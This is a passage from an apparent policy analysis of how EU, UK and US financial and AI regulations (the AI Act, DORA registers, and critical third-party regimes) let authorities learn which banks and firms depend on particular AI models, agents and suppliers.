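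Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property. If the identity-checking agent systematically rejected applicants of one nationality, the software firm might have to report it. The firm would also have to investigate, and could trace the fault to the other company's agent. The authority would then learn about one interconnection, but only after it had caused harm.

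If a wrong exchange rate caused the payments agent to lose money, Article 73 would not apply, because that agent is probably not high-risk. Article 73 also does not require anyone to report an outage that stops several agents at once, unless the consequences for at least one high-risk system are serious enough.

### The power to ask about the supply chain

Market surveillance authorities can also use ordinary product law. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lets them require information about a product's supply chain, its distribution network, the quantities on the market and other models with the same technical characteristics. Article 74 of the AI Act applies this power to all AI systems the Act covers, whether or not they are high-risk.

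The power to ask about similar products is useful for AI. If an authority found that the loan agent leaked personal data because of a flaw in the laboratory's model, it could ask the software firm which of its other products used the same model. It could also ask about the supply chain, which might reveal the tools and services the firm had built into the agent.

Authorities can demand only information relevant to compliance with the rules that apply to the product. For high-risk systems, Article 15 gives them a good reason to ask about dependencies, because it requires these systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Authorities would find it much harder to justify the same request for the payments agent. The Act bans certain harmful practices and requires some systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, but neither rule has much to do with which provider's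 exchange-rate server an agent calls.

In principle, this power also covers the equipment supplier, because it provides and uses its own agent. A national authority could ask the supplier which open-weight model the agent runs on (link 6) if it suspected a breach that made the answer relevant, but not merely to learn who depends on that model. The power probably does not cover the tool server's operator, because the operator neither provides nor uses an AI system.

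If a national authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system without information that only the laboratory has, it can also ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Article 75 then gives the Office 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

### How analysts apply these rules to agents

In June 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit, published *Ahead of the Curve*, one of the early studies of this problem. The report called on the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents (Werner, 2025, *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*). Its analysis, presented in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), treats an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", the software that lets the model use tools and act. The Act's rules on models apply to the model and its rules on systems apply to the whole agent, with different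 duties depending on the level of risk.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* similarly explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and constitutes an AI system. This approach avoids a gap in the Act's coverage of agents as such, but it splits the information about them. For the loan agent, the laboratory would keep a file on the model, the software firm would keep another on the system, and different authorities would supervise the two companies.

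The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new Annex XIV, where it appears in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The addition creates no new duty to report.

Agents that belong to different companies are harder to fit into this scheme. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) distinguishes such agents from those under one provider's control. A single provider can document how its agents work together as part of one system. When the payments agent negotiates with the equipment supplier's agent (link 5), each company can describe only its own side, and neither has to combine its records with the other's.

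The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice recognises that some risks emerge only when agents interact. But *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, by Gardhouse and Oueslati, points out that the Code gives no guidance on whether model providers are responsible for these risks or what they should do about them. The Commission may get more advice on this from its Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. According to Uuk, the Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future work.

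### Could the Commission demand a customer list under Article 91?

Article 91 covers only information needed to assess whether the model provider complies with the Act. The Commission could justify a request for customers' names only if it identified a duty that it could not check without them.

The Commission could cite the duty to give documentation to downstream providers as grounds for asking a laboratory to name some of the firms that build on its model. It could then ask those firms whether they could get the documents. A sample of 20 firms would probably be enough, so this duty does not justify a demand for thousands of names.

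Article 55 offers a better basis for models with systemic risk, because it requires their providers to assess and reduce risks from the models' use. The Code of Practice lists the number of business users, access to tools and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of such risk. The Commission could reasonably argue that it cannot judge a provider's assessment without knowing how widely banks and power companies rely on the model.

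The laboratory would have a strong argument against a first request if it replied that totals for each industry would serve the same purpose without exposing its customers. If those totals showed that half the payment firms in one country used the model, the Commission would have a much better reason to ask the laboratory to name the largest ones and describe what it knew about their agents' access to payment systems. After an incident, the Commission could also ask which customers and outside systems were affected.

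Article 91 also lets the Commission request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must ask for the information, which must be "necessary and proportionate" for its tasks, including warning about systemic risks. The request need not be part of a check on a particular company's compliance, so it could support a study of how far European industry relies on a few models. The panel would still have to justify its request, and a demand for a full customer list would be hard to defend as proportionate.

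Article 91 therefore probably supports requests for usage figures and the names of selected customers, but not for a complete, regularly updated customer register. A list of connected agents would be even harder to obtain, because the laboratory may not know which tools and agents its customers' products connect to. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask those customers directly unless they are also model providers.

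## DORA: the EU's register of financial firms' technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, is the closest working example of compulsory dependency reporting. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to keep a structured record of their technology supply contracts and show it to their supervisors. Supervisors can ask for the record without suspecting a breach, and the duty applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk.

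DORA covers 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies and crypto-asset providers. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in September that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that AI agents are starting to gain discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

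### What firms must record and report

Article 28(3) of DORA requires each firm to keep a "register of information" on all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services provided through ICT systems to internal or external users "on an ongoing basis".

At least once a year, the firm must tell its national supervisor how many new contracts it has signed and what kinds of supplier, service and business function they involve. It must hand over all or part of the register on request. It must also give timely notice of any planned contract that supports a "critical or important function", meaning a function whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. In practice, national authorities collect the full registers every year, because the European supervisors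 use them to identify critical suppliers.

Firms have to keep the register up to date between these collections. If a bank moved its payments agent to a new supplier last week, its supervisor could ask for the current register today instead of waiting for next year's. Each member state sets its own penalties for financial firms that break these rules.

### Sample entries for a payments agent

The register consists of 15 templates, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out column by column. Four keys link the templates: the contract's reference number, an identification code for each firm and supplier, a code for the business function, and the type of ICT service.

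The identification codes let a supervisor combine registers from different firms. Most suppliers use a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character international code. Suppliers established in the EU may instead use a European Unique Identifier (EUID), which comes from national business registers. The bank also records each supplier's ultimate parent company, so a supervisor can add up contracts with several subsidiaries of one group.

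Suppose the bank in the example network buys its payments agent under contract PAY-017 and classifies payments as a critical function. The software firm hosts the agent with the same cloud provider that runs the laboratory's model. The bank would enter these rows in template B_05.02, which covers the supply chain. A real register would use codes instead of names.

| Contract | Type of service | Supplier | Rank | Who receives this supplier's service |
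|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-017 | S19 | Software firm | 1 | Left blank for a direct supplier |
| PAY-017 | S19 | US laboratory | 2 | Software firm |
| PAY-017 | S19 | Cloud provider | 2 | Software firm |
| PAY-017 | S19 | Cloud provider | 3 | US laboratory |

The rank shows how far a supplier is from the bank. A direct supplier is always rank 1, its own suppliers are rank 2, and so on. These four rows record links 1, 2 and 3 of the example network and show that the software firm and the laboratory both depend on the same cloud provider.

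Other templates describe the contract and how much it matters to the bank.

| Template | What the bank might enter |
|---|---|
| B_02.01, contract | Standalone contract, €2 million a year |
| B_02.02, details of the service | Supports function F12, 90 days' notice to end the contract, data stored in Ireland, "full reliance" |
| B_05.01, supplier | The software firm's LEI, head office country and ultimate parent |
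| B_06.01, function | F12, payments, critical, must recover within 4 hours |
| B_07.01, assessment | Highly complex to replace, exit plan in place, no alternative supplier identified |

With these entries from every bank, a supervisor could search for the laboratory's LEI, count the banks that depend on it and see how quickly each needs its payments to recover. None of the American powers or AI Act duties described so far routinely produces data that would show this.

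The entries contain much less information about AI. The register gives every supplier in a chain the same service type as the main contract, so the laboratory's row contains S19, the code for software as a service. The row does not show that the laboratory supplies a model and the cloud provider supplies computing. The list of 19 service types has no code for AI, so a supervisor would have to search for AI companies by name. The templates also have no column for the model or its version, so the register would not change if the laboratory released a new version that spent money with fewer checks.

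In template B_07.01, firms assess how hard a supplier is to replace, but the template mainly covers direct suppliers, along with the first outside subcontractor when the bank buys through a company in its own group. The bank could therefore describe the software firm as easy to replace even if all the rival agents on the market used the same laboratory's model. Firms may add their own information to the register, so a bank could name the model behind each agent, but the regulation doesn't require it.

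### Subcontractors that a bank may leave out

The rows for the laboratory and the cloud provider appear only because the bank classified payments as critical. For other functions, it would normally record just the software firm. The bank makes this classification itself, so whether the supervisor sees links 2 and 3 depends on the bank's judgement about one business function.

Firms may not consider most of their AI uses critical, as the British survey of AI in finance suggested. That survey's test differs from DORA's, but if European banks take a similar view, their registers will omit most of the laboratories behind the AI products they buy.

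Even for a critical function, the bank records only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, which the European Commission explains as those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. The laboratory clearly meets this test if the agent cannot work without its model. If the software firm can switch automatically to another laboratory's model, it might tell the bank that an outage at either laboratory would be harmless. The bank could then leave both laboratories out of the register, although a hostile instruction hidden in one of the models could still cause serious losses.

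Excluding minor subcontractors is sensible in general, because a large supplier may have thousands of them and a bank could not check them all. But the test concerns disruption, so it suits AI less well than cloud hosting, where damage usually comes from outages. An AI model can do damage while it is running normally, if it gives wrong answers or follows someone else's instructions.

Banks that build agents within their own group have to report more. If the bank's technology subsidiary had built the payments agent on the laboratory's model, the bank would have to record the laboratory as the first subcontractor outside the group, even if the function was not critical. A bank that buys the model directly records the laboratory as a direct supplier, whatever the function.

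The bank depends on the software firm for the information to fill in the lower ranks. It must ensure, through the software firm, that any subcontractors it records for critical functions have a valid LEI or EUID. The bank's contract with the software firm must state whether the firm may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. For critical functions, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect the firm and copy important documents. These terms could help a supervisor verify link 2 at its source, although the software firm is not a financial company.

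### Is access to a model an ICT service?

Many companies reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Such access almost certainly counts as an ICT service, because the laboratory provides a digital service over the internet to an outside user for as long as the account stays open.

A bank whose software calls a model every day probably receives the service "on an ongoing basis", even if it pays for each request with no minimum commitment, because the definition concerns how the supplier provides the service and does not mention how the customer pays. A laboratory could object that pay-per-request use is not ongoing, and it might be right about a bank employee who tests a model for one afternoon.

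European supervisors appear to take the same view. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that oversight under DORA could eventually reach specialist AI companies. DORA allows direct oversight only of companies that provide ICT services, so these remarks imply that AI developers can be such companies. But the remarks are not binding, and banks still have to apply the definition to their own contracts.

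They also have to choose a service type. They could defensibly record direct access to the laboratory's model as software as a service (S19), a cloud platform (S18) or data analysis (S06). If banks choose different codes, a supervisor could still match the contracts by the laboratory's LEI, but could not rely on the codes to count how many banks buy access to models.

In January 2025, the European Commission clarified how the definition applies when a regulated financial firm supplies technology as part of a regulated financial service. The customer should generally treat the whole arrangement as a financial service. So if another bank provided the payments agent as part of a payment service, the agent might not appear in the register.

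Open-weight models are harder to record. The service types include licences for software that customers run on their own premises (S13), so a bank should record a paid licence that comes with support and updates. If the bank downloads a free model, it is hard to identify any ongoing service. A bank that ran such a model on rented computers would record the cloud provider but probably not the developer. If fifty banks ran the same flawed model this way, their registers would probably list their cloud contracts but not the model they shared.

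### Tools and agents without a supply contract

The register records contracts, so it works poorly for an agent that chooses its own tools. How the exchange-rate server (link 4) appears in the register depends on who arranged access to it.

| How the agent came to use the tool server | Entry in the bank's register |
|---|---|
| The bank signed up for continuing access | Rank 1 |
| The software firm signed up, and payments would stop without the server | Rank 2, because payments are critical |
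| The software firm signed up, but the agent has a backup source | Probably none |
| The agent found the server while working | Probably none |

The third case could still be expensive, because a backup source protects the bank from an outage but not from a wrong exchange rate.

In the last case, a single request is not an ongoing service, even if the agent arguably created a contract for the bank by accepting the website's terms of use. If the agent returned to the server thousands of times a day for a year, the service would start to look ongoing, and the bank would have a stronger reason to record it. The bank would then need an LEI or EUID for the server's operator, unless the operator was an individual. A small company that published exchange rates as a sideline and had no relationship with any bank might have no reason to supply one.

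Link 5, the negotiation with the equipment supplier's agent, does not belong in the register, because neither the supplier nor its agent provides the bank with an ICT service. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines on suppliers of non-ICT services in September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains, but they are unlikely to apply because the bank is buying goods.

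The same gap exists between two regulated firms. If two banks' AI agents traded with each other all day, both banks would have to keep registers, but neither would list the other unless one supplied the other with technology. DORA's register therefore covers dependencies but not interconnections as such, even when the supervisor has authority over both firms.

A supervisor could fill some of these gaps by asking firms for more information. Article 28(3) lets it demand, along with the register, any information it considers necessary to supervise the firm effectively. Article 8 also requires firms to document which of their processes depend on ICT suppliers, and to identify their interconnections with the suppliers that support critical functions. A supervisor could reasonably ask the bank for a list of the tools and outside agents that its payments agent dealt with in the past month. If the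 bank kept logs, the list would reveal its side of links 4 and 5.

Link 6 would stay hidden, because DORA does not apply to the equipment supplier. Outside finance, the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) requires many larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and to report significant incidents. However, it has no register comparable to DORA's.

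### How accurate the registers are

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, tested the register in 2024 with about 1,000 financial firms that volunteered before it became compulsory. The authorities published a summary of the results on 17 December 2024, according to the timeline in Grace GRC's *Regulation EU 2022/2554*. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five.

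Whether that is good enough depends on which checks a register failed. A missing contract date would hardly affect a map of dependencies, but a wrong identification code could make one laboratory look like two, and the supervisor would then underestimate how many banks relied on it. The volunteers may have been better prepared than the average firm, but they were also filling in a complicated new form for the first time, in an exercise meant to find mistakes.

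The authorities and the European Commission had already disagreed over identification codes. The authorities' draft relied on the LEI, but the Commission rejected the draft in September 2024 because the Commission wanted to let EU suppliers use the EUID as well. This saves some suppliers the cost of obtaining an LEI, but one bank may record a supplier under its LEI while another uses its EUID. Under the final rules, firms are to give both codes where available, yet the column for the second code is optional in the template.

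The first compulsory collection followed in 2025, when national authorities had until 30 April to send the registers to the European authorities. That September, the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) corrected the instructions on supplier codes, after firms had submitted their first registers. The 2026 collection was due by 31 March and covered contracts as they stood at the end of 2025. Submission procedures still differed between national authorities, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* (2026).

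By December 2026, the central data were therefore almost a year old. That delay is tolerable for cloud contracts, which often last for years, but long for AI agents.

DORA also makes firms report major ICT incidents, and these reports offer a separate way to judge how much suppliers matter. Third parties caused a third of ICT failures, according to the European authorities' first annual report, cited in Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The ECB found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The two figures count different events, but both are high enough to justify collecting data on suppliers. Neither shows how many of the incidents involved AI.

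Supervisors are particularly concerned about AI suppliers. The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the financial system's main vulnerabilities. In November, the ECB warned that AI was concentrating banks' and funds' activities with a few American suppliers, and advised firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank could start that map from its DORA register, but it would have to work out for itself which suppliers' products contain AI and whose models they use.

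### From registers to a list of critical suppliers

Under Article 31, the European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system as a whole. They must consider four criteria, and the right-hand column shows what would be relevant to each if they assessed the US laboratory.

| Criterion | Relevant facts about the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Effect of a large-scale failure | How many financial firms it serves, and the total value of their assets |
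| Importance of the firms that rely on it | How many systemically important banks use it, and how far other financial firms depend on those banks |
| Reliance for critical or important functions | Banks' direct use of its models, and their use through software firms |
| Difficulty of replacing it | The number of real alternatives, and the cost and risk of moving to one |

The third criterion is well suited to AI because it counts reliance through subcontractors. A laboratory with few bank contracts could still qualify if enough of the banks' other suppliers used its models for critical functions. But if banks classify their AI uses as less important, the registers will omit the laboratory wherever it is a subcontractor, and the authorities will underestimate how critical it is.

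A supplier has six weeks to respond after the authorities notify it of their assessment. It can also ask to be designated. The law exempts some suppliers, including financial firms that provide ICT services to other financial firms, and companies that operate in only one member state and serve only firms active solely in that state.

The authorities published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025, after collecting data from the registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It names 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), as well as Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). Others run data centres and networks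 or sell technology made for financial services (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025).

No specialist AI developer is on the 2025 list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and sell cloud services, and Article 31 requires the authorities to assess the services of a corporate group as a whole. Oversight can therefore extend to the models that these groups sell to financial firms. It does not directly cover an independent laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, even if a bank uses its models through a designated cloud provider.

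The authorities must update the list every year, so a revision was due in late 2026. At the Paris conference in December, officials were still discussing AI developers as future candidates for the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the officials expect direct oversight of specialist AI providers as financial firms rely more on them. Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury had designated nine suppliers by November 2026 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

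### What the overseer can demand

One of the three European authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical supplier. Under Article 37, the overseer can require all the information it needs for its duties, including contracts, audit reports, incident reports and details of the companies the supplier has outsourced work to. As under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the supplier may decline a simple request but must comply with a formal decision. Any information it gives in response to a simple request must not be wrong or misleading.

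Articles 38 and 39 let the overseer examine records, summon the supplier's representatives to explain them, request records of data traffic and inspect business premises. The overseer could use these powers to obtain far more detail than a register provides. It could ask the cloud provider in the example network which AI laboratories use its data centres to serve European banks, and whether those laboratories would all fail together.

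If the authorities designated the laboratory itself, the overseer could ask which software firms use the laboratory's model in products for banks. This request would have a firmer legal basis than a similar one under the AI Act, where the AI Office has to connect its questions mainly to the laboratory's compliance with rules on models. The overseer has to assess the risk that the supplier poses to financial firms, and it cannot do that without knowing which firms rely on the supplier. It could not use this reasoning to demand the names of hospitals or retailers that use the model.

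A supplier that does not comply with a demand for information or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The overseer must first give it at least 30 days to comply, and the penalty can run for no more than six months. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, or €250 million over six months. The AI Act's maximum fine for the same company would be six times that total.

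After an investigation, the overseer can recommend changes, for example to prevent a single point of failure or to stop a risky subcontract with a company outside the EU. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. A supplier that rejects them does not face the daily penalty, but the overseer can publicly name a supplier that fails to reply or gives an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order could harm the banks too, so supervisors must consider the risk to the banks' operations and give them time to adjust.

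Most leading AI laboratories are American, so the overseer's powers outside the EU matter. A non-EU supplier must establish an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated; otherwise, financial firms may not use its services. The overseer deals first with the subsidiary and any premises in the EU. It can inspect premises elsewhere only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the first list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. An American laboratory could refuse an inspection of its headquarters. The overseer would then have to rely on information obtained through the subsidiary, and could take the resulting gaps into account in its recommendations.

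## Powers over critical suppliers to finance in the United Kingdom and the United States

British and American financial supervisors can also question the technology companies that banks rely on. In Britain, the Treasury must first designate a supplier as a critical third party. In the United States, banking agencies can examine any company that performs certain services for a bank, without designating it. Congress has also passed a law that directly requires financial firms to report their links with one another.

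### How the British Treasury designates a supplier

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the British regime by adding a chapter to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under section 312L, the Treasury can designate a company that provides services to financial firms if the Treasury believes that a failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how many and what kinds of firms use the services, and how much the services matter to activities essential to the financial system or the wider economy.

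The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the oversight. Designation usually begins with a recommendation from one of them and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation. Either way, the Treasury must give the company written notice and consider its objections.

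This test fits AI dependencies better than the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk because it depends on who would suffer from a failure rather than how much computation trained the model. A small model that handled most British card payments could meet the test.

It is less clear whether the test covers a laboratory that reaches banks only through other suppliers. DORA's criteria expressly count reliance through subcontractors, but section 312L refers only to a person who "provides services to" financial firms. If the US laboratory in the example network sold its model only to the software firm, it could argue that it provides no service to the bank. Most large laboratories also sell directly to banks, so the Treasury could probably designate them. Even then, the regulators can make rules only about services to financial firms, and a laboratory might dispute whether that includes banks'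 indirect use of its model.

### Nine designations, but no specialist AI developer

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it, and they applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised this delay in its report of 20 January, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee said it was "not clear" why the Treasury had been "so slow" to use its powers, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). It called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and on the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses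 concern over current approach to AI*.

The Treasury has since designated two groups. The first designation, announced in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), took effect on 13 July and covers Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight.

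The Treasury has therefore met the committee's request for cloud providers but, as of early December, not for specialist AI developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only their "systemic" services to finance, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury did not specify in its announcement whether those services include AI models.

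Recent figures strengthen the committee's argument. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (those that matter most) at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026). Whether that calls for designating a particular laboratory depends on how many of those systems use its model.

### What a designated supplier must record

The three regulators set out the detailed duties in parallel rules, including the FCA's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024). Under these rules, the timetable for the four cloud providers is as follows.

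| Duty | Time limit | Date for the cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment of compliance, sent to the regulators | 3 months after designation | 13 October 2026 |
| Map of resources and interconnections | 12 months after designation | 13 July 2027 |
| Incident plan, and a first exercise with some of its financial customers | 12 months after designation | 13 July 2027 |
| Further self-assessments | Every year | From 2027 |

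The mapping duty seems very close to what a regulator of AI agents would want. For each systemic service, the supplier must document the people, assets, technology and supporting services it uses, including "key nth-party providers", which are the companies in its supply chain that are essential to the service. It must also document the "internal and external interconnections and interdependencies" between these resources and update the map regularly.

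But the map covers only what the supplier relies on, so it can leave out the supplier's customers. Suppose the Treasury had designated the cloud provider in the example network. The provider's map would not have to show that the US laboratory's model runs on the provider's computers (link 3), because the laboratory is a customer. The laboratory would have to appear only if the provider used the laboratory's model to deliver a systemic service, for example by reselling access to banks.

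If the Treasury designated the laboratory instead, the laboratory would have to map its reliance on the cloud provider, but not the tools that customers connect to its model or the outside agents that interact with customers' agents. Suppliers must also assess, test and record each change to a systemic service before introducing it. The regulators could therefore demand the records of a model update, even if nobody had to report the update itself.

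The rules require a supplier to prepare the map but not to submit it routinely. The regulators must ask for it.

### What the regulators learn after an incident

A designated supplier must report an incident as soon as practicable, update the report when circumstances change significantly, and send a final report after resolving the problem. The first report goes to the regulators and the affected financial firms. It describes the incident, the services affected and, if known, the cause. The supplier names the affected firms only to the regulators.

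This list is the most direct record of dependencies that the rules produce, because it names firms that rely on the service. But the supplier lists only the firms it knows about, so an AI laboratory that sells through a software firm might name few of the banks that use its model.

The definition of an incident suits AI fairly well because it covers serious disruption, including when a service does not perform as intended. A model that stayed online but began approving false invoices could therefore trigger a report. Under DORA, by contrast, a bank may leave a subcontractor out of its register if an outage there would do no harm.

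Regulated firms will soon have to report serious incidents under similar rules. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) explains that the regulator would receive reports of a problem at a critical supplier from both the supplier and the affected firms, and that it expects each to have information the other lacks. If the supplier's list left out a bank, that bank's report could reveal the connection.

### Demanding information and punishing refusal

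Section 312P lets the regulators demand information and documents that they reasonably need to oversee critical third parties. They can question the supplier, other companies in its group, its controllers and certain staff. They can also require a report from an outside expert at the supplier's expense, and investigators can seek a warrant to enter premises.

Regulators have less power over the suppliers' own suppliers. The rules require a designated supplier to take reasonable steps to ensure that its key nth-party providers cooperate and give the regulators access to relevant information, but the section does not let regulators demand documents from a company merely because it is such a provider. A designated laboratory would probably add these duties to its cloud contract, but a much larger cloud provider might refuse the terms.

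The regulators could use section 312P to fill the gap in the cloud provider's map by asking which AI laboratories serve British banks from the same data centre. The answer would help them judge how far an outage might spread. They would find it harder to justify asking about laboratories that serve only hospitals or retailers.

If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, restrict its services to finance or ban it from providing them. The chapter gives them no power to fine it. They may impose a ban only if satisfied that it would not threaten financial stability, so the threat of a ban is weakest against the suppliers that banks need most. They could still bar firms from signing new contracts with a supplier while letting existing ones continue.

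The regulators can also order a supplier to do, or stop doing, anything they specify if that appears necessary or expedient for their objectives. A regulator could use this power to make a designated laboratory log the tools its model calls when working for banks. DORA's overseer can only recommend such a change, so the British power is stronger in this respect, even though it is not backed by fines. The supplier can challenge an order before a tribunal.

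The British rules apply wherever a supplier carries out its services, and the Treasury has designated American companies including BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P. A foreign supplier needs only a UK address for receiving documents, whereas DORA requires a local subsidiary. An American laboratory could face these duties directly, though enforcing them against a company with no British assets would be difficult. British regulators have agreed with the EU's financial supervisors to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, several of which both sides have designated.

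Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Britain's own register, from 2027

To choose which suppliers to recommend, the regulators need to know which ones firms share. They will start collecting this information systematically under rules that take effect on 18 March 2027, set out in the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) and the matching PRA statement.

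Banks, insurers, larger investment firms, payment companies and some others will have to submit an annual register of their "material" arrangements with third parties. An arrangement is material if its failure could cause intolerable harm to clients, endanger the financial system, or cast serious doubt on the firm's ability to meet its main regulatory obligations. The three regulators will share one template, which includes a ranking of companies in the supply chain so that the regulators can find suppliers on which many firms depend.

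During the FCA's consultation, firms said they struggle to get information about suppliers they don't deal with directly. The regulators kept the ranking anyway, because many important services rely on several providers. They also kept the Legal Entity Identifier to match suppliers, but let firms enter "not applicable" for a company without one. Firms can record a small tool operator more easily this way, but without a shared code it is harder to notice when several banks use the same one.

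The British definition of a third-party arrangement is broader than DORA's definition of an ICT service. Some consultation respondents asked the FCA to cover only services provided on a recurrent or ongoing basis, as DORA does. The FCA refused, reasoning that a one-off service can be risky too. The FCA's *Material Third Party Reporting* (2026) lists AI models and open-source software from outside developers as examples of third-party arrangements. A bank that downloads a free model and uses it for something important may therefore have to report it, which DORA probably does not require.

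But DORA covers all ICT service contracts, while the British register will cover only material arrangements. This is how the example network might look if the bank were British.

| Link | Likely treatment in the British register |
|---|---|
| 1. Software firm's payments agent | Included if its failure would seriously disrupt payments |
| 2 and 3. Laboratory and cloud provider | Probably included in the supply chain ranking for link 1 |
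| 4. Exchange-rate server | Could qualify, because the FCA normally treats real-time market data as material when an important service depends on it |
| 5. Equipment supplier's agent | Normally excluded, since the FCA does not generally regard buying office supplies as material |
| 6. Equipment supplier's open-weight model | Excluded, because the supplier is not a financial firm |

The FCA also lists "AI models for trading" among the services it would normally expect to be material when they are key to an important business service. This should cover many trading agents, but it would not reveal which other agents they trade with, because a counterparty to a trade is not a supplier.

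Firms must also notify the regulators before they enter into a material arrangement or change one significantly. Changing a key subcontractor can count as significant, so if the software firm replaced the laboratory's model with a rival's, the bank might have to report it. The regulators could then learn of the change months before the next annual register. Local branches of foreign banks must submit the register but do not have to send these notifications, so a European bank's London branch would report once a year.

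The regulators expect to open the first collection of registers at the end of the 12-month preparation period, according to the FCA's *Reporting material third party arrangements*, and firms will then have 90 days to respond. If the collection opened on 18 March 2027, the registers would be due by 16 June. A designation based on them would take about another six months, so they may not lead to the designation of an AI laboratory before December 2027. The Treasury could designate one sooner on other evidence.

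### The American power to examine a bank's suppliers

The United States has no comparable list of critical suppliers, but its federal bank regulators have had the power to examine bank suppliers for decades. Section 7(c) of the Bank Service Company Act (12 U.S.C. 1867(c)) applies when a bank has someone else perform services covered by the Act, "by contract or otherwise". The bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Depending on the bank, the regulator is the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

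The bank must also notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. If an American subsidiary of the bank in the example network signs a contract for the payments agent on 1 March and the agent starts work in April, the notice is due by 31 March.

That notice would reveal little beyond link 1. The Act requires the bank to report its service relationship with the software firm, but not to name the laboratory or cloud provider behind that firm. It does not require a new notice when the software firm changes its model or when the contract ends. A regulator that compiled every notice would therefore have a list of contracts that banks had signed at some point, rather than a current map of their dependencies. In 2023, the three agencies advised banks to keep an inventory of their third-party relationships, but this advice does not oblige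 banks to submit the inventory routinely.

The examination power can obtain much more detail. Examiners can look at how a supplier performs its work for a bank, including its security and its own suppliers, and can ask which other banks it serves. But they have to choose a supplier to examine, and the examination is meant to check its services to banks, not to survey all its customers.

### Does an AI laboratory perform a bank service?

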